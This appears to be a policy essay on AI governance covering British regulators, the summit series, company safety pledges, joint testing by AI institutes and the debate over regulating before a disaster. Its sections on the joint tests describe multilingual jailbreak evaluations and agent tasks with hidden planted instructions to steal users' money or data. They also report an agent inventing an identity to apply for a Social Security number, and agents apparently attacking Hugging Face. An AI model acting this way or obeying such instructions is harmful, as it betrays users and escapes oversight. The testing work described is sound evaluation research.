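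Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI with medicines, which can do enormous good and serious damage and have a specialist regulator in every developed country. Breeze wondered whether electricity might be a closer comparison. Governments leave factories, hospitals and toys to the bodies that understand them, rather than having one regulator for everything that uses electricity. Each comparison seems to fit part of the subject. A frontier model is like a medicine in that one company makes it and could submit it for testing. The thousands of uses that other firms find for it are more like the uses of electricity.

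The regulators who gave evidence were unenthusiastic about a single AI regulator, but they have an interest in the matter because it would take over some of their responsibilities. Stephenson wanted the government to fund the existing regulators properly before anything else. *AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor, 2026) makes the more serious objection that a central body could lack the knowledge to judge AI in fields as different as healthcare and legal services. The child benefit case supports this objection, because a national AI regulator would have had the testers but might not have thought to ask about the Irish border.

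The Open Rights Group, a privacy campaign group, also wants a new watchdog, independent of government and industry, that could block uses of AI and require audits (MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026)). The need for independence is a good reason to create a new body where the state itself uses AI, as in welfare and policing.

A shared unit that lends testers to sector regulators looks like the best use of scarce staff, as long as somebody also has authority over the gaps between regulators. The final decision on a bank's lending model should stay with the regulator that understands banks. For uses that no single regulator is responsible for, such as a chatbot that drifts from companionship into therapy, a central body with legal powers would be better than a meeting of four regulators each responsible for part of the problem. In its reply to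 the committee, the government did not commit to a bill or a new body, and said it would keep the current framework under review.

### The United States and the European Union

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition across most of the economy, opened an inquiry into AI developers in 2026. It did not need an AI law to do so, because its ban on unfair and deceptive practices covers companies' claims about the safety of their products, and it can order companies to hand over information. These broad powers let it reach developers directly, which most British sector regulators cannot do. However, the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first offence under that ban. Its independence is also in doubt, because President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in 2025.

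In the European Union, the AI Office deals with general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of the AI Act's rules on particular uses, such as hiring and credit. Member states had until August 2025 to name these authorities, and many missed the deadline. Funding and staffing them is harder. The Act requires each country to give its authorities enough money and enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection and fundamental rights, and to report to the Commission on those resources every two years. A government can still underfund or understaff its authorities, but it has to report the shortage. In Britain, the quarterly reports that the Commons science committee wanted in 2024 could also have revealed shortages, if they had covered the regulators' staff and budgets.

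## Summits, company pledges and joint testing between countries

A regulator in one country can do little about a model that a company trains in another. Since November 2023, governments have therefore met each other and the developers at a series of international summits on AI. Summits can help governments find out more, even though they have no laboratories and no power to fine anyone. Heads of government like to have something to announce at a summit, which encourages them to set up new institutes. Developers find it harder to refuse access when presidents ask for it in public. Governments that distrust each other's experts can commission a scientific review together. If a company promises to publish something by the next summit, everyone has a date by which to check that it did.

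### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park. About 150 people attended, including ministers, executives and researchers. The European Union and 28 countries, among them the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that frontier models might cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate, but took on no specific duties.

A smaller group of governments, without China, went further and agreed with leading developers that states should have a part in testing models before and after release. The developers did not name any models or set dates. In February 2024 the AI Security Institute reported that it had begun testing models before release. That November, a year after the summit, it and the American institute published their first joint pre-release test, which covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.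 A joint test of OpenAI's o1 followed in December.

These joint tests also depended on an April 2024 agreement in which the two institutes promised to test models together, share access to them and exchange staff. Despite this agreement, the White House asked developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI.

The summit was more successful at creating institutes. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) credits it with the institutes in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada. That overstates its role in Britain, where the taskforce that became AISI was already six months old. But the approaching summit seems to have sped up the taskforce's work. Two days before the summit opened, the taskforce reported that it had tripled its research capacity since September.

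The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a shared review of the science, which became the International AI Safety Report.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit six months later. Ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration, calling for AI to be safe, innovative and inclusive and for national rules to be compatible. China did not sign but did not rule out taking part in later summits, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy.

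The summit is better known for the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed them at first and four joined later, including most of the leading American developers and three Chinese ones. Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Each also promised to set a threshold for intolerable risk and explain what it would do if a model reached or exceeded it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strongest promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company could not keep the risk below its threshold.

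The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish a safety framework setting all this out, which gave outsiders something to check.

### How well the companies kept their promises

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) found that 12 companies had published a safety framework by May 2025, three months after the pledge's deadline. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reported that 8 of the 20 signatories still had not, so the number that had kept the promise apparently did not rise in those six months. The eight included all three Chinese signatories: MiniMax, 01.AI and Zhipu. Zhipu is now called Z.ai, and both AISI and the American institute later tested its GLM-5.2 model.

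A company can publish a framework that commits it to very little, so *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria drew on risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They covered how a company looks for, measures and reduces risks, and who in the company is responsible for them.

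The scores were low. The researchers, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, say this may be natural, because aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. They were more concerned that the commitments were too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do or check afterwards whether it had kept them. Suppose the developer of the water-plant model had promised "appropriate safeguards" against severe cyber risks. It could release the model whatever its tests showed and still claim to have kept that promise. If it had promised to hold back any model that reached the pumps in more than one attempt in ten, outsiders with the test results could tell whether it had done so.

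A low score depends partly on the choice of criteria and weights, which a company could reasonably dispute. The complaint that the frameworks are vague is harder to dispute, since anyone can check it by reading them.

Even a precise framework is useful only if the company follows it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* notes that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company does, and proposes that companies hire a third party to check. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, had promised to do so.

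The Seoul record supports critics of the summits who say that unenforced promises are worth little. Eight companies missed a public deadline by nine months, and the commitments provided no penalty. But the promises did produce 12 frameworks that might not otherwise exist, and legislators then used them as a basis for legal duties. Stelling and colleagues observe that new laws increasingly rely on the frameworks to hold companies to account. Large developers in California, for example, must now publish one, and the state can seek a fine if they don't follow it. Unfortunately, companies can keep the vague wording in their frameworks when the law lets them write their own.

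Another criticism is that developers set the agenda. *From Turing to Tomorrow* reports that the Seoul commitments were inspired by frameworks already adopted by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies under scrutiny. Each signatory also chose its own threshold, so a company could set one high enough that it would never have to stop.

In 2024, though, only the developers had written such frameworks, and governments had little experience, so copying the developers was a sensible way to begin. Copying becomes harder to defend as institutes learn more, because officials who have tested dozens of models can propose thresholds themselves. AISI started to help in September 2024, when it invited companies and researchers to a closed conference on designing the frameworks, although the companies still made the final decisions about what to promise.

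### Paris, New Delhi and Geneva

France hosted the next summit in February 2025, with India as co-chair. It was called the AI Action Summit, dropping the word "safety". About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. China signed this time, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

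President Macron announced €109bn of investment in AI in France at the summit. The deadline for the Seoul frameworks, which might have been the main business of the meeting, attracted much less attention.

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was the first of the series held in the Global South. India reported nearly 300,000 participants, about 2,000 times as many as at Bletchley. According to NDTV's *Switzerland To Host Next AI Summit, Keen To Learn From India*, the closing Delhi Declaration emphasised safety, regulation, inclusion and the leadership of developing countries. It would have been hard to press a few developers about their tests at a meeting with so many people and themes.

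Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* gives the summit's two priorities as AI that brings prosperity to everyone, and AI that is trustworthy, responsible and safe. The Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out its plans. The government expects to spend nearly 6 million francs organising the event, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* reports.

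The summits' focus has clearly moved from safety towards investment and development. Defenders can argue that this was necessary to attract more countries. A government with no frontier developer has little reason to send its president to discuss thresholds, but it will come to talk about hospitals, schools and jobs. Once there, it may also agree to something on safety. Safety also remains on the programme in Geneva.

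The Paris and New Delhi summits produced nothing like the Seoul commitments, which named the companies, what they had to produce and the deadline. The Swiss could easily fix this by asking each of the twenty signatories to bring an independent review of whether it had followed its framework, and by reading out the names of those that came without one.

### The international network and its first test

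While the summits grew, the institutes kept working together in a smaller group. Governments agreed at Seoul to link their institutes, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In late 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already removed from their own names.

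The network has published three joint tests. Unlike the pre-release tests that AISI and the American institute ran together, these are mainly attempts to learn how to test. Institutes need this practice because a result from the Japanese institute is of little use to the British one if the two would have scored the same answer differently.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot for the San Francisco meeting. They ran three benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. Adan and colleagues report that the model did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba on a test of general knowledge in 14 languages.

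### Ten languages

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes started with 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Native speakers translated them or corrected machine translations, producing more than 6,000 new prompts.

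A second model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and human annotators then checked its judgments. On average, people accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. The report does not disclose which model had which rate.

Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Jailbreaks got past the safeguards most often, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. On privacy, though, English scored 8 percentage points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

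The automated judge disagreed with the human annotators in 18.9% of Japanese cases, 15.0% of Telugu cases and 10.6% of Mandarin cases. Often the judge accepted an answer because it began with a warning, even though the model then gave the harmful information. One prompt, for example, asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in and recommended getting legal advice. The judge rated the answer acceptable, but the human annotator thought it helped someone violate the man's privacy.

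Countries also disagreed about what counts as harmful. Canadian annotators found that a prompt about copying *The Waste Land* did not test anything in Canada, because T. S. Eliot's copyright expired there in 2016. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, models tended to avoid a blunt "no", which would sound rude, so a tester who counts only outright refusals would miss many polite ones.

### Agents

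In July 2025 the network published a third exercise, on AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cyber-attacks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The agents worked with simulated tools so that a successful fraud would not cost anyone money.

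Some tasks were plainly criminal, and the agent passed if it refused. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The agent passed if it ignored that instruction. A third kind contained a trap. For example, the agent was asked to publish a file of posts, one of which included a password, and it passed if it left the password out or asked the user what to do.

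The better agent passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%. Not all of the failures were harmful, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use the tools. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Even the best results on agent tasks were worse than the weakest category in the earlier language test, which suggests that safeguards developed for conversation do not transfer well to agents. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the drop cannot be measured exactly.

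The institutes ran each agent once per language. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a 95% margin of error of about eight percentage points. The better agent's pass rate ranged from 33% to 57% across the languages, so the difference between the highest and lowest is probably real, but a gap of three or four points between two languages could easily be due to chance.

Automated judging was much less accurate here than in the language test. The stronger of two automated judges disagreed with people in 15 to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the weaker in 23 to 41%. People passed about 35% of all attempts, so a judge that failed every attempt would have disagreed with them about 35% of the time overall, less often than the weaker judge did in its worst language. Both judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were too strict.

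The exercise also showed that a poor simulation can make a test less reliable. Agents' usual search commands failed on an imitation of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, because the imitation did not support them. Some agents noticed that the setting was artificial. One invented an identity and used it to apply for a US Social Security number, then advised the user to treat such simulations responsibly.

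### Who led and who took part

The table, based on Adan and colleagues, counts the exercises in which an institute had a recorded role, led some of the work, or ran models itself.

| Institute | Took part | Led | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
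| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The report on the pilot names only its three leaders, so the other members may have done more than the table shows. The United States led the pilot, commented on the second exercise and took no part in the third. By October 2026, more than a year after the third exercise, Adan and colleagues had found no fourth. The members still meet, and in February 2026 they published a summary of where they agreed and disagreed on evaluating AI. But models have changed a great deal since July 2025, and the members have not published any shared practice on the current ones.

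Critics also object that the summits and the network leave out poorer countries. Segun and colleagues, a group of African researchers and practitioners, found that only 26.8% of the African states measured had taken any concrete action on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. They wrote that no African country had a dedicated safety institute, although Kenya was already a member of the network. Adan and Wiaterek co-wrote both papers, so the discrepancy probably comes from different definitions of an institute. Segun and colleagues want an African institute, tests in at least 25 African languages and a yearly forum on AI safety under the African Union.

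Small groups work faster, and no government will share weapons secrets with a hundred others, so it makes sense to keep some tests within a small circle. But for tests of language and fraud, the network needs people who know the places concerned. In the third exercise, the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Telugu and Hindi are Indian languages, and India is not a member. The network's own results support admitting more countries, because they show that a model which behaves well in English may not do so in other languages.

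Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. This would slow the leading institutes somewhat, but they would get tests from people who know which frauds are common in Nairobi or Hyderabad.

### The White House accord and the US–China dialogue

Some of the most recent pledges were made outside the summit series. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to set up internal controls, make a board committee responsible for them, and hire an external auditor. No court can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

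The accord improves on the Seoul commitments in one respect, because anyone can check whether a company has appointed an auditor by the deadline at the end of 2026. However, companies can keep the auditors' findings private. The accord will add little to the government's own capacity unless officials see the auditors' reports and employ people who can judge them.

Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the Chinese government called the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. The two sides planned to hold the next exchange by November.

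If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese power station, a quick explanation through an incident channel might stop Beijing from treating the attack as an act of war. But American officials could explain the attack only if they knew what had happened, and in July 2026 OpenAI took days to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Each government would first need its developers to report incidents quickly, which American federal law does not require.

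### The Manchester Compact

Burnham announced in September 2026 that AI would be at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency the following year. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that he cast Britain as an "honest broker". By the end of November he had a name for the agreement he wanted, the Manchester Compact, and four guardrails to base it on.

The G20 has some advantages over the AI summits. Its members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, which together account for 85% of the world's economic output and two-thirds of its people, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*. The United States and China are both members, and most of the countries that Segun and colleagues worry about are represented through the African Union. But the G20 works by consensus, so any large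 member can weaken the text, and the Compact will probably be no stronger than what Trump and Xi will both accept.

Timing is another problem, because AISI has warned that AI development could speed up considerably in 2027, and the leaders do not meet in Manchester until 27 and 28 November that year. Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait until then to act, according to HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, seeks G20 accord*. IBTimes UK reports in *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* that he told MPs Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. AISI is due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami. These could help sooner than the Compact, because institutes and developers can adopt them without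 waiting for a treaty.

Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. In a speech reported in ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026), he recalled that small working groups agreed on principles, which each country put into effect itself. He wants to use the same method to secure the transparency and access that governments need to prepare for AI.

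The comparison is encouraging about the method, but it overlooks that in 2008 the G20's members already had central banks and bank supervisors to carry out what their leaders agreed. Only eight of the G20's 21 members belong to the network of AI institutes. A principle of independent checks will have little effect in a country where nobody can carry them out. Burnham's offer to lend AISI's expertise to other governments would help, though AISI has barely enough specialists for its own work.

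The other difference is that the banks had already failed. G20 leaders met within two months of Lehman Brothers' collapse because voters were losing their jobs and savings. Burnham is asking them to agree on AI before it has done damage on anything like that scale.

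## Arguments for and against regulating before a serious harm

Even people who take the risks of AI seriously disagree about whether Burnham is right that governments should impose binding duties on developers before a salient harm occurs. A salient harm is one serious and visible enough to change what the public and legislators demand, such as a cyber-attack that leaves a city without water for a week.

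The difficult question is whether a developer that has broken no existing law, and whose models have not yet done serious harm, should have to hand its models to testers, publish a report or hold back a release. Funding AISI and enforcing data protection law against a company that uses AI are much less controversial.

According to the UK government's text of his October 2023 speech, Sunak refused "to rush to regulate" AI partly because it was difficult to write laws for something nobody yet fully understood. AISI's research weakens that reason every year. But he also had a presumption in favour of innovation, which he called a point of principle, and more research does not affect that reason.

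President Trump prefers discretion to rules. In September 2026 he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president (Associated Press, 2026). His administration restricted Anthropic's models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before any disaster, but it did not first publish a standard for when it would intervene. Supporters of passing a law soon include the House of Commons business committee, campaigners such as ControlAI and some AI researchers.

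### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the underlying problem in 1980. While a technology is young, he wrote, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote the passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* and complain that people cite it more often than they engage with his arguments.

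A technology becomes harder to control as people build their businesses and habits around it. A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, adds that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while its harms tend to be delayed and shared. The people who gain therefore have more reason to organise. For example, if a hospital ran its records, rotas and letters on one company's model and a regulator ordered the model off the market, the hospital's managers would lobby against the order alongside the company. Anthropic's planned flotation could have a similar effect, because pension funds that bought its shares would lose money if a new rule cut its profits.

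The same article points out that people have controlled technologies in the past, although the dilemma, taken literally, implies that nobody ever can. For example, governments let millions of polluting cars onto the road and cut their emissions later. Acting late like this is good enough only if the damage in the meantime is gradual and reversible.

The article also finds that the dilemma is milder when a new technology does harm through a familiar mechanism. A model that attacks a company still exploits software flaws, stolen passwords and deceived employees, so officials can foresee much of the damage without knowing how the model works. Loss of control would be a mechanism with few precedents. Uncertainty about future harm is therefore a poor reason to delay rules on cyber-attacks, but a better reason to delay detailed rules on loss of control. Regulating loss of control late could also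 do the most harm, however.

Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes. His remedies, which Genus and Stirling list, include keeping several options open, making systems more tolerant of error and managing how entrenched a technology becomes. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) objects that designing flexible technology also takes foresight, since the designer has to guess what will need changing. That is a problem for the people who design a model, but a hospital can keep its options open by contracting with a second supplier, without guessing why it might drop the first. An open-weight model is much less flexible, because nobody can recall it.

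### Irreversible harms and badly aimed rules

Some harms, such as deaths in an epidemic of an engineered virus, cannot be undone or made good by compensating the victims. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares AI regulation to lockdowns and border closures, which work best before a disease has spread, when officials know least about it. The case for strong action can therefore weaken as the evidence improves, because acting later achieves less.

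Opponents reply that officials who know little will often restrict the wrong thing. Some laws, including the EU's AI Act, use the amount of computing power that went into training a model to help decide which models need extra precautions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can now also improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers, which a threshold based on training does not count. The law could then burden a large, harmless model and miss a smaller, dangerous one.

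The damage from such a mistake depends on what the rule requires. Requiring developers to register models above the threshold would create some unnecessary paperwork, while banning their release could deprive the public of a useful model. The comparison with pandemics is also weaker here, because a government can lift a lockdown in a day, while a statute can stay in force long after the reasons for it have gone. Parliament could reduce this risk by making an early AI law expire after, say, three years unless renewed.

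It is also easy to exaggerate how little people know about AI. On the day of Sunak's speech, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called the idea that people do not understand AI "overly bleak" and said it ignored a great deal of research on how AI works and how to reduce its social and ethical risks (Oxford Sparks, *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech*, 2023). His objection is persuasive for discrimination, which researchers can measure in systems already in use. The evidence on weapons and loss of control was much thinner in 2023, so Sunak's question was fair for those dangers.

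### Slow laws and hasty laws

Scholars call the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technology the "pacing problem", a term that *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies to AI. Bengio and colleagues write that the best models improve significantly from month to month, while major laws typically take years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. A government that started drafting a law after a disaster might wait just as long before it could enforce it.

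The slowness of legislation is an argument against early law too. If a bill takes three years, ministers have to write it for models that do not exist yet. One solution is a short statute that gives a regulator broad powers and leaves the technical detail to regulations, which officials can update. But the officials have to be skilled enough to do this, and the approach moves power from Parliament to ministers, which is what Smith disliked about the British government's October clause.

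Legislators can act faster after a disaster, but they then tend to write a law aimed at the last accident. Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991, which Parliament rushed through after a series of attacks, is a well-known example. Supporters of waiting can reply that a disaster shows which danger is real and produces votes that no forecast could. They are right about the votes, but ministers could draft a bill in advance and introduce it when they have the votes to pass it. That would save drafting time, but not the time needed to recruit and train a regulator's staff.

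### The costs of early rules

Compliance costs favour large firms. Duties that cost £5m a year would take 0.025% of revenue at a company with a turnover of £20bn, but 25% at one with a turnover of £20m. A large developer can easily afford to comply with rules that would ruin a challenger, and may even welcome them. A law can avoid much of this by exempting small companies. Few small companies train frontier models anyway, because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. The objection is stronger against rules that cover everyone who adapts or sells a model.

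Delayed benefits are a harder problem. A rule strict enough to stop more dangerous models will usually also hold up more safe ones. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models a market of regulators for AI companies, calls this "over-regulation". If a model that would have helped chemists find a drug arrives six months late, some patients will wait longer for the drug, but nobody will file an incident report about the delay. Officials are more likely to be blamed for harm they allowed than for benefits they delayed, so they have a reason to be too cautious.

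Supporters of early law can answer that a disaster might delay the benefits of AI more than the law would. Bengio and colleagues warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption, but it is hard to say by how much. A better answer is that many duties, such as reporting incidents, need not delay a release.

Developers might also move abroad to avoid strict rules, which economists call regulatory arbitrage. According to Bengio and colleagues, a country may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow its own companies if it thinks other countries are not doing the same. Trump had this worry about China when he rejected a longer testing period.

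A company's incentive to move abroad depends on what a rule covers. A British rule on training would apply to a laboratory in London but not to one in Dubai, so the company would have a reason to leave. The AI Act covers models on sale in the European Union wherever they were trained, so a developer that left Paris would still have to comply unless it gave up its European customers.

Another argument for early rules is based on competition. A developer that delays a model for more tests may lose customers to a less cautious rival. If the law requires the same tests of every company in that market, the cautious developer no longer has this disadvantage. The argument holds if the tests are worth doing and competition discourages companies from doing them, even without a forecast of catastrophe.

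### Is existing law enough?

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, wants governments to keep the existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risks. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote him as an example of a view they oppose. Marginal risk, like uplift in weapons tests, is the danger that AI adds to what people can do without it. Existing law gives developers a reason to be careful, because people injured by a product can often sue.

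Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether liability law is suitable for general-purpose AI. If a criminal used the water-plant model, through another company's app, to attack a plant whose owner had not updated its software, the victims could blame the developer, the app's maker, the plant's owner or the criminal. They might need the developer's private records to show which design choice made the attack possible. Even if they won, the developer could not pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does least to deter the largest harms.

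Geography can also limit existing law. Getty Images sued Stability AI in Britain over an image generator. Breese reports that Getty dropped its claim about training because, by the time of the trial, it accepted that there was no evidence the training had taken place in the country. Liability is a poor substitute for rules when harms are rare, enormous and hard to trace. It works better for frequent, modest harms with a clear cause, such as a chatbot misleading a customer about a refund.

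### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, which the governments at Bletchley Park commissioned, calls the problem of timing the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, contributed to the 2026 edition, which makes no policy recommendations.

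This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, but Collingridge expected people to learn a technology's effects eventually, when it had become difficult to control. With AI, even late knowledge may be incomplete. A developer may replace a model before a two-year study of it is finished, so a government that insists on conclusive evidence about current models could wait indefinitely.

Bengio and colleagues describe robust evidence on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but they have to rely more on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks that depend on future abilities. Some of the missing evidence exists inside AI companies, and the rest is getting harder to collect as models become better at recognising tests.

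Governments can pass laws to obtain evidence that companies hold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) starts from the evidence dilemma and discusses public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reporting of harmful events. Such laws would bind developers before a disaster without committing the government to a view of which models are too dangerous to release.

### Who has to prove what

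In 2024, researchers began to argue about how much evidence a government needs before it regulates AI, prompted by California's SB 1047. The bill would have made developers of very large models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress, and several colleagues objected that there was "little scientific evidence" of such harm from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence, though he said that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

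Five days before the veto, 17 researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) that evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" if legislators pursue "highly committal policy". They warned that if legislators passed a significant law without clearly understanding the risks, it might do more harm than good. They still wanted governments to act, and called for more transparency, monitoring of harms after release and more research on marginal risk. They also suggested that a register of capable models might help.

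Transformer expressed suspicion of the sudden enthusiasm for evidence-based policy. It noted that many of its advocates doubted AI could ever be catastrophic, and often implied that policy should not address such risks until people knew more.

Arvind Narayanan, one of the 17, takes a firmer position in *AI Snake Oil* (2024), written with Sayash Kapoor. They consider it "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people at most tasks, because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate. They also argue against the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should restrict a grave danger before anyone has proved it. They think policymakers should not act on speculative estimates.

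A probability estimate such as 2% would have no measurements behind it. But a government that decides not to regulate also relies on a judgement that the danger is small enough to leave unregulated. It can improve that judgement without a probability by studying how the harm could happen, as AISI did when it watched a model take over a simulated network.

Casper and colleagues reply to the 17 that the existing evidence is biased. For example, Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat produced threats against users in 2023. Researchers also neglect harms that are hard to measure in a laboratory, and a system can look safe until its first disastrous failure. Many researchers work for the technology companies or take their money. Casper and colleagues add that five of the 17 had industry affiliations that the statement did not disclose. A note that several authors had unlisted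 affiliations was later added to the statement. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it does not show that the 17's argument is wrong.

Casper and colleagues base their proposal on the difference between "substantive" and "process" regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, for example by banning the release of certain models. Process regulation covers how they do it, for example by requiring them to register a model or assess its risks. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to hurry with process rules, which produce the missing evidence. They list 15 measures for gathering it. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had nine of these in full and five in part, while Britain had only its institute.

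Companies might object that the measures are too burdensome, but Casper and colleagues point out that major developers have already promised to carry out some of the most demanding ones, such as risk assessments. Companies might also fear that reporting duties would lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded legislators, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information.

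The second reply is convincing. The first reply works for registration, where they call the cost of including the wrong company "practically negligible". It works less well for independent risk assessments, which need testers, who are scarce, and access to the model.

The two groups are fairly close on process rules. In 2025 Bommasani and many of the same colleagues published another article, in *Science*, recommending that governments require major developers to disclose more about their safety practices. Stanford HAI's *Top scholars call for evidence-based approach to AI policy* also stresses their view that governments can help scientists reach a consensus. That autumn Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed California's transparency law.

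The harder question is who should bear the burden of proof for a substantive rule. If the government must prove that a model is dangerous before restricting it, a developer can gain by withholding evidence. Requiring developers to prove that their models are safe gives them a strong reason to test them, but without settled safety tests for frontier models, this requirement could amount to a ban.

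The law could split the burden of proof between developers and the government. It could require developers to test their models and hand over the results, since they can produce this evidence more cheaply than anyone else. The government would then have to justify any order to delay or withdraw a model. Developers would gain less by withholding evidence, and they would not have to prove that a model will never cause serious harm, which is impossible.

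### A simple model of the decision

A calculation can help show what people disagree about. Let p be the chance of a serious harm over some period, and H the size of that harm in pounds. Early rules would avoid a share r of the harm, and late rules a smaller share s. Late rules may still avoid some harm because a government might pass them just in time or use them to limit the damage.

The expected loss is p × H × (1 − r) with early rules and p × H × (1 − s) with late ones. Subtracting the first from the second gives the benefit of acting early. Early rules therefore pay if:

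p × H × (r − s) > C

Here C is the extra cost of early rules, including compliance, delayed benefits and mistakes.

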